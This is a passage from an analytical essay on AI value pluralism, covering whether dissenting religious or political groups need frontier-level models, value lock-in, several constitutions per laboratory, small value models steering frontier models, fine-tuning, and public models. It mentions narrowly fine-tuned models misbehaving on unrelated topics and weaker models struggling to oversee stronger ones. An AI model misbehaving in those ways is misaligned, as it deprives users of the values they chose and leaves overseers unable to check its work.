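New technologies often start with few suppliers, so the narrow choice at the frontier may be temporary. Television is one example, since digital broadcasting ended the shortage of frequencies that had worried Moldova. But while channels were few, Moldova required balance from those it had. The frontier in AI also keeps moving, whereas a television signal from ten years ago still works. Many suppliers may soon offer what today's best model can do, but by then only a handful of companies will have the newest capability. Sharp and colleagues note that very few firms can afford to train the most capable models, and that will remain true as long as each generation costs more than the last.

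### Does a short delay matter?

People who deny premise 1 can say that dissenters wait only a few months for any given level of capability. For most purposes this is a good answer. If a task will remain useful for ten years, someone who waits six months loses a twentieth of the benefit. Few people think they live under a monopoly of values because they have to wait longer than that for a new medicine to become affordable.

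Others reply that some decisions can't be delayed. The table gives rough, hypothetical examples in which a frontier model is assumed to gain the necessary ability on the day a matter opens, and dissenters to get it six months later.

| Matter | How long it stays open | Effect of a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a grandmother's letters | Indefinitely | Half a year's wait |
| Negotiating a three-year pay deal | Six weeks | Possibly worse pay for three years |
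| Commenting on a zoning plan | Eight weeks | The ability arrives after the county has decided |
| Shaping a technical standard for AI agents | Two years | A quarter of the time is gone |

The lag does the most harm when a decision is made quickly and its result lasts. Six months is an optimistic estimate of the lag for a retrained model, since the clearest examples were more than a year behind. Voters and legislators can reverse most public decisions, though. The church can ask the county to amend its plan next year, but it will then have to win another contest against whatever the company's agents can do by then.

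The worry about lasting harm is strongest for decisions that shape AI itself. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay comparing a future with one dominant AI project to a future with many, lists value lock-in among the dangers of a single project. Whoever controlled that project could permanently embed values that large parts of the world's population reject. The essay also gives the case against spreading control. More groups could use AI to attack others with biological or cyber weapons, some might try to seize power, and rivals could fail to cooperate even when all of them would benefit. It describes the two sets of risks as hard to weigh against each other.

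The essay's extreme case is a single controller, but several companies compete at the frontier today. They could still entrench similar values unintentionally if legislators, courts and standards bodies all draft their documents with models that share the same defaults. That seems more likely than a deliberate takeover. It would also be easier to undo, because no single company could stop people from building alternatives and reopening the question. *Model Plurality* argues that pluralism should make it possible for new values to emerge. This adds to the concern, because values that nobody holds yet can't influence the decisions people make now.

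AI could also widen the gap by speeding up its own development. Suppose closed models take six months to double the length of the tasks they can handle, and each doubling speeds up research enough that the next one takes a quarter less time. Suppose also that open developers follow the same path six months behind. After the first six months, closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can. About a year later, they can handle tasks five and a half times as long, although the lag is still six months.

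This pattern couldn't continue, because it implies an infinite number of doublings within two years. But even a short spell of it would undermine the reassurance that dissenters are only months behind. The outcome depends on whether open developers benefit as much from AI's help as closed ones do. They should share much of the gain because they can rent the best public models for their research, though not the models that closed laboratories haven't released. If the supply of chips limits research more than the supply of ideas does, better models will speed up everyone's work less, and the gap will grow more slowly.

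Governments may not be able to wait. Sharp and colleagues describe a familiar dilemma in regulating technology: regulators who act early have to rely on guesses, while those who act later face habits and interests that are hard to change. They also think some states might sell weaker versions of their best agents abroad. Dissenters in other countries would then lag because of a deliberate policy, and waiting would not help them.

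### Parity only for contests and public decisions

These arguments point towards an intermediate position. Dissenters need only a good enough model for threshold tasks, but they have a claim to parity in contests and in public decisions, because those decisions bind people whether or not they agree.

This position follows Raz on private life and Rawls on politics, and it leaves developers as free as Kukathas wanted wherever one person's choice of model doesn't affect anyone else. It also explains why a lag that is harmless for bedtime stories could be serious for the church in its dispute with the county.

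The argument's weakest part is the claim about private contests, which Rawls didn't make. As Sharp and colleagues point out, societies already tolerate large differences in the quality of people's lawyers and financial advisers. The agents in *Project Deal* changed prices by a few dollars, and a good lawyer can change them by much more. Pattison and colleagues consider it an open question whether unequal agents are more troubling than the inequalities we already have. They add that agents could reduce some of those inequalities, such as online platforms' power over their users.

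An important difference between the two cases is that legal aid can get a poor client a better lawyer, but even a rich Baptist can't buy a frontier model with Baptist defaults, because nobody sells one. The Baptist could still buy a secular frontier agent to haggle over a car, and it's hard to see what conviction that would offend. So even in contests, the claim to a choice of values is strong only when the agent's values affect what it does for its owner.

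This narrows the position considerably. In an ordinary negotiation, a user can state most of what matters in a few instructions. Of the eight tasks compared earlier, only running an organisation's agents combines competition with thousands of unsupervised value judgements. A Catholic hospital has about as strong a claim to parity as any private body could have if it competes with secular hospitals for staff and contracts and wants its agents to handle both as a Catholic would.

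Public decisions need different treatment, because the people they affect often aren't the ones using the model. If a county uses a frontier model to rank housing applications, a Muslim applicant gains nothing from the availability of Fanar, or even of a Muslim frontier model, because the county chooses the model. The applicant needs a say in which values are used in the ranking and a way to challenge the result. A wide choice of models for private customers would provide neither.

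The line between threshold tasks and contests also moves as other people's models improve, so someone would have to keep redrawing it. Kukathas would ask who gets that power and how soon the strongest groups will capture it.

Finally, the position may demand more than it appears to. A frontier model that can run a Catholic hospital's agents can also write Catholic bedtime stories, so anyone who builds it for the contests also provides parity for everything else. The position demands much less than full parity only if governments can make the contests fairer, for example by matching agents of similar strength or limiting how many submissions one company can make to a zoning inquiry.

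## How could people with dissenting values get frontier capability?

Nobody sells a Catholic hospital a frontier model that works as a Catholic would. Instructions can change what a closed model writes, but they may not affect the thousands of small choices it makes when it works alone as an agent. The hospital could get a Catholic frontier model if a leading laboratory trained a Catholic version of its best model or let the hospital retrain that model. A public body could also build a frontier model that anyone may retrain. In the meantime, the hospital can use a small Catholic model to direct a secular frontier one, which requires only an ordinary customer account with the laboratory.

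### Several constitutions from one laboratory

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading laboratory should write many constitutions, reflecting different sets of values, and train a different AI on each. The laboratory would pay for pretraining once and repeat only the post-training for each constitution. People could also see which values each AI was trained on. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with a constitution, whereas training on raters' preferences leaves the values unstated.

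There is some evidence that this would work. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a constitution that drew on public input, and the model did as well on language and mathematics as one trained on the developer's principles. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on example answers based on four constitutions from different ethical systems. They use their results to support the persona selection hypothesis, which holds that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training brings some of them out. If that is right, a frontier model has already learned a lot about how a thoughtful Catholic would reason, and the laboratory mostly has to make that character the default.

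Training a model to complete long tasks could still weaken the values it learned earlier. Anthropic reports that the benefits of training on its constitution lasted through this later stage, according to Lawfare, a website about law and security. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose those values for its own model, and nobody has shown the same result for a Catholic or socialist constitution in a frontier model.

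Results from Mitic and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could do more for people with a few well-chosen versions of its model than with many similar ones. They calculated how far the best available model falls short of what each person in their study wanted. Two hypothetical models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, reduced the average shortfall by 47% compared with all 23 real models together. Adding three such models to the real ones cut it by up to 81%, and by up to 64% for the worst-served group. However, these hypothetical models put all their weight on one value, and few people would want an assistant designed only around autonomy.

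*A Thousand AI Constitutions* gives risk as one of four reasons to diversify. If every copy of a model has the same flaw, all the copies can fail at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a firm should hold to cover losses from its AI agents in all but the worst 1% of cases. The firm should hold $2,245 for a single agent. For a fleet of 256, it should hold $153 per agent if the agents are independent, because they rarely fail together, and $782 per agent if they share a base model.

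The same calculation counts against relying on constitutions alone. A laboratory's Catholic and socialist models would share a base, so they would probably share many technical failures. More versions also mean more chances to get one badly wrong. If each constitution had a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one among twenty would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Diversity therefore protects well against mistakes in ordinary advice, because it limits how many people each mistake affects, but poorly against help with a biological weapon, where one bad model is enough.

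So every version would need the same hard limits. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism Not a Single Moral Operating System* similarly proposes models with different moral temperaments but bright-line rules against acts such as murder and child abuse. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) argues that varied systems can be as safe as uniform ones if people can audit and reverse every change and high-risk actions have to pass a check. But it says this takes more monitoring, and that only evidence can show whether the benefits are worth it.

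The paper also appeals to political legitimacy, since people have more reason to accept a powerful technology if one version of it reflects their values. But the laboratory would decide which constitutions to offer and how faithfully to train on them. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes this encouragement of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the document, but Anthropic can rewrite the passage whenever it likes.

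AI leaders know the danger of concentrated control. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) reports that in 2017 two OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, urged Elon Musk against a structure that would have let him become a dictator if he chose. Offering customers several AI constitutions would give them more choice but would not limit the power of whoever decides which constitutions to offer.

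Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give part of that power to a People's AI Constitution Council. Citizens would select three constitutions, and the government would support them through its purchasing. This would make the choice more legitimate, but with only three to pick, a council that reflects the majority might choose constitutions that all suit the majority. A sect of 5,000 would have no assurance that any of them came close enough to its own values.

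The paper also argues that diversification produces emergent value, which I take to mean benefits from different AIs working together. A Catholic and a socialist model reviewing the same hospital plan might each notice people the other had overlooked, but they might also just disagree. This is the least certain of the four arguments, because research teams benefit from differences in knowledge but may not benefit as much from differences in values.

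The remaining reason is to avoid locking in one set of values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose values change as people use AI and influence one another. In the model, groups can become alike because people copy each other, or because the developer's constitution pulls everyone towards its values. The constitution has this effect even when people influence one another only weakly.

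Many constitutions would influence users in different directions, which should help. But each could still narrow the views of its own users. A laboratory's Catholic constitution could make Catholics more alike, or preserve opinions they would otherwise have revised, so its users would need a way to amend it. *Living constitutions* compares this with the dispute between originalist lawyers, who hold that a constitution's meaning is fixed when it is adopted, and living constitutionalists, who want it to respond to changing circumstances and values.

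Cost limits how many versions of a model with different values a laboratory can offer. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. If that cost is $2 billion, and training and testing each extra version costs another $10 million, twenty versions would add $200 million, or 10%, while a thousand would add $10 billion, five times the cost of the original model. The laboratory should also test how agents with different values interact, and the number of possible pairs rises from 190 with twenty versions to 499,500 with a thousand.

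Twenty versions look affordable if enough customers want them. But the laboratory could drop any of them, and would probably start with the least popular when it ran short of computing power. A government that dislikes a constitution could also press the laboratory to withdraw it.

### A small model with the user's values and a large one with the skills

Dissenters who can't get a laboratory to change its model can still surround that model with others. The idea goes back to Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*. Their system works in three steps:

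1. Developers train a small "community model" on texts that represent each group, such as a culture or a political camp.
2. When someone asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it.
3. A large general model uses the comments to produce the answer.

In the last step, the large model can use the comments in three ways, which match the three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished. It can summarise all the comments, so that the answer covers a range of views. It can base its answer on the comment that fits a perspective the user has requested. Or it can answer once after reading each community's comment and average the results, weighted by population. Suppose 60% of a country belongs to one community and 40% to another. If the model would say yes with a probability of 0.9 after reading the first community's comment and 0.2 after reading the second's, the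 combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Feng and colleagues reported that this improved pluralism across many models and datasets. The large model can be closed, because the system needs only its replies. The community models also need fairly little extra computing power. Each has about 7 billion parameters, so five add 35 billion, less than a tenth of the size of a 400-billion-parameter model.

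Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that the method relies on a strong and hard-to-test assumption that each community model represents its community well. Feng and colleagues themselves expect that collecting enough text from each group may be difficult, and that people who belong to several groups will raise new problems. For example, a Catholic trade unionist may not want an average of the Catholic model and the trade-union model.

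The hospital also faces the problem that the large model writes the final answer, so it can soften or ignore the Catholic comment. A later design, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by basing the final choice on the user's values. A model scores several possible answers on six moral foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It sees all the answers together, along with five similar examples that people have already rated, and gives a reason before each score. An ordinary formula then selects the answer whose scores are closest to the user's profile.

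Suppose the pastor's profile is 0.8 for care, 0.7 for authority and 0.9 for sanctity, and there are three possible answers to a couple considering divorce. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Answer | Care | Authority | Sanctity | Distance from the pastor's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic and secular | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Stern and religious | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
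| Gentle and religious | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The formula selects the gentle religious answer. Each of the six foundations has seven possible levels, which gives 117,649 possible profiles, and the model only has to score the answers once to serve all of them. Adams and colleagues ran their tests on a single workstation graphics card, and the method matched people's profiles better than the alternatives they tried. But six numbers leave out a lot, so a Baptist and an observant Muslim could have the same profile and want very different advice.

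Adams and colleagues used answers to moral questions that people had posted on Reddit. A dissenter could instead have a frontier model write the candidate answers and run the scoring on a small open model at home. But the formula can only select from the candidates it is given. If each candidate independently has a chance p of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of n is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05, twelve candidates give a 46% chance and fifty give 92%, at more than four times the price. In practice the chance would be lower, because a model's answers to the same request tend to resemble one another. The dissenter would do better to ask the frontier model for religious answers and then use the small model to choose among them.

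A more ambitious design has the user's model direct the whole task. The hospital's Catholic model would set the goals, hand the technical subtasks to a frontier model and evaluate the results. For instance, to choose a medical equipment supplier, it might have the frontier model read 300 pages of specifications and compare running costs, then weigh the results against the hospital's principles.

This only works if a weaker model can judge a stronger one's work. It often can when there is an independent check, such as running the tests on a program it couldn't have written or confirming that a set of accounts balances. But it can't reliably tell whether a long legal argument contains a subtle error. In Anthropic's market, even people didn't notice when their agents had got them worse deals.

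The hospital mainly needs its small model to check whether the frontier model's work fits Catholic values, which may take much less skill than checking whether the work is technically right. Suppose the frontier model makes 1,000 purchasing decisions, 20 of which conflict with the hospital's principles. If the small model flags 80% of the conflicts and 5% of the other decisions, it will catch 16 conflicts, miss 4 and raise 49 false alarms. Reviewing 65 decisions instead of 1,000 would be a real help to the staff, though the 4 missed conflicts might include the worst.

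The small model can evaluate only the information it receives. If the frontier model provides just a shortlist of speakers for the pastor's youth meetings, the pastor's model can't consider the other candidates. It should instead get all forty, with the facts about each, and make the shortlist itself. The same rule would help the hospital, but it becomes expensive and slow when a task contains thousands of such choices, and the frontier model's summaries may already be slanted. Past some point, the user's model is doing most of the task itself, so its weaker capabilities matter again.

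A supplier could also cut the hospital off or change the frontier model without warning. Konwinski describes how, in 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some responses to users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. Using a frontier model for subtasks isn't the same as training a rival, but a supplier might struggle to tell the difference if a group saved the results to improve its own model. If the hospital lost access, it would still have its Catholic model and could connect it to another company's frontier model.

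### Retraining a closed model

Laboratories could let customers change the frontier model directly. Typically, the customer uploads example answers, and the laboratory uses them to retrain the model or a small set of added parameters. Only that customer can use the result, and the weights stay on the laboratory's servers. The hospital could then put its own values into the training data instead of choosing from the options a laboratory offers.

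Companies have sold fine-tuning services for years, mostly to teach models a house style or a specialised task. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o, then one of its best models, in August 2024, and Amazon's cloud service offered it later that year for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family. These services show that a company can sell fine-tuning without publishing weights, but both models are now far behind the frontier. If a company allows fine-tuning only for its small or old models, its customers get a lagging model and less independence than open weights would give them.

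There is little public evidence on how well anyone can change a frontier model's values this way, so smaller models have to serve as a guide. Jo fine-tuned a very small Llama model on Americans' answers to survey questions. On questions not used in training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero means a perfect match. Training on one subject helped with another only if the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

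The side effects were harder to predict. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its creative ability. A much larger model might lose less ability, but a hospital that pays for frontier skill would need to test the retrained model on a wide range of tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to religion.

The company also has to test the retrained model. Narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on topics far removed from its training examples, so the company has good reason to inspect customers' examples and check the model's refusals. This gives it a veto over the values customers can train into the model. It might accept a Catholic hospital's examples about abortion but reject a sect's examples about refusing blood transfusions. Some of those decisions would protect patients, but others would enforce the company's own moral outlook in the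 name of safety, and the customer might not be able to tell which.

Uploading and training could be cheap, but testing at the frontier might cost far more. The hospital would also have to repeat much of the work for each new model, because added parameters trained for one model don't fit the next. When the provider retires the old model, the hospital loses its version too. But it can keep its examples and tests and take them to another provider, so a careful customer would treat those as the main investment.

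### A public model at the frontier

Dissenters would not need the laboratories' permission to use a model that public or non-profit bodies built and published. Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and businesses, in which people from universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing, the latest models and skilled staff. He reports that researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create it.

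He compares this with the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made shared rules that anyone could build on. The comparison is a better argument for openness than for the plan. Writing rules for connecting computers takes talent, but it doesn't cost billions of dollars to write each new version. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that computing in the 1970s was getting smaller and more distributed, while AI needs ever more data, computing power and electricity. It raises the concern that the few parties able to pay will capture all the economic value.

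Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, and says it isn't meant to recreate those laboratories. He hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to methods that richer laboratories overlook. That could happen, but closed laboratories can copy any method the commons publishes and run it with more computing power. The commons would probably shorten the lag but not end it.

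Current public funding is much smaller. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to a project for open scientific models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. If a frontier model costs $2 billion, that would pay for about a thirteenth of one. Apertus and Fanar, the public models already described, are well behind the frontier.

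A public body could get more for its money by retraining the best open-weight model for many groups at once. On the costs assumed above, twenty versions would together cost a tenth as much as one frontier model. Versions based on Kimi K3.1 Pro could have come out about five months behind the frontier, by the earlier estimate. That would be a large improvement for groups whose models now trail by more than a year, though still short of parity. But the plan depends on Moonshot or another company continuing to publish strong models.

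Public ownership also doesn't settle whose values go into the model. *Living constitutions* asks who should write the first constitution for a national ("sovereign") model and what would make it legitimate. A country's religious minority might find that the national model suits them no better than Claude does. If the weights are open, they can at least retrain it, and nobody can take back the copies. But a new government could still cancel the next model, and the one the minority has would then keep falling further behind the frontier.

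Publishing a frontier model's weights would let people remove its safeguards as well as its values. Konwinski takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and doesn't want openness regardless of the risk. A public body could keep its strongest model on its own computers and let approved groups retrain it there. A hospital, for example, would then depend on that body's approval instead of a company's. This may be better if the body has to give reasons and a court can review them.

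### The routes compared

For now, a Catholic hospital should probably use its own model alongside a frontier one and leave the choices it cares most about to its own model or its staff. Having a leading laboratory offer versions of its model with a few extra constitutions looks like the cheapest way to get different values at the frontier, because retraining a model for one customer helps only that customer. But both the extra constitutions and the retraining require a laboratory's agreement, and a public model is the only option that would remain if every laboratory refused. The costs in the table assume $2 billion for a frontier model and $10 million for each retrained and tested version.

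| Route | Capability reached | Depth of value change | Cost | Dependence on a single company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several constitutions from one laboratory | Frontier | Potentially deep, but untested for dissenting values at the frontier | $10 million per version | Very high, since the laboratory writes, trains and can withdraw every version |
| Small model paired with a frontier model | Near the frontier on technical work, lower on judgement | Deep only in the choices the small model makes | Low to start, higher if the small model checks everything | Moderate, since users can switch suppliers |
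| Retraining of a closed model | That of the best model the provider lets customers retrain | Potentially deep, within the provider's limits | Up to $10 million, much of it again for each new model | High, though customers can keep their examples and tests |
| New public open model | Probably behind the frontier | Deep, since anyone can retrain it | $2 billion or more to compete at the frontier | Low, but high dependence on public funding |
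| Public retraining of existing open models | About five months behind at best | Deep | $10 million per version | Moderate, since few companies publish strong open models |
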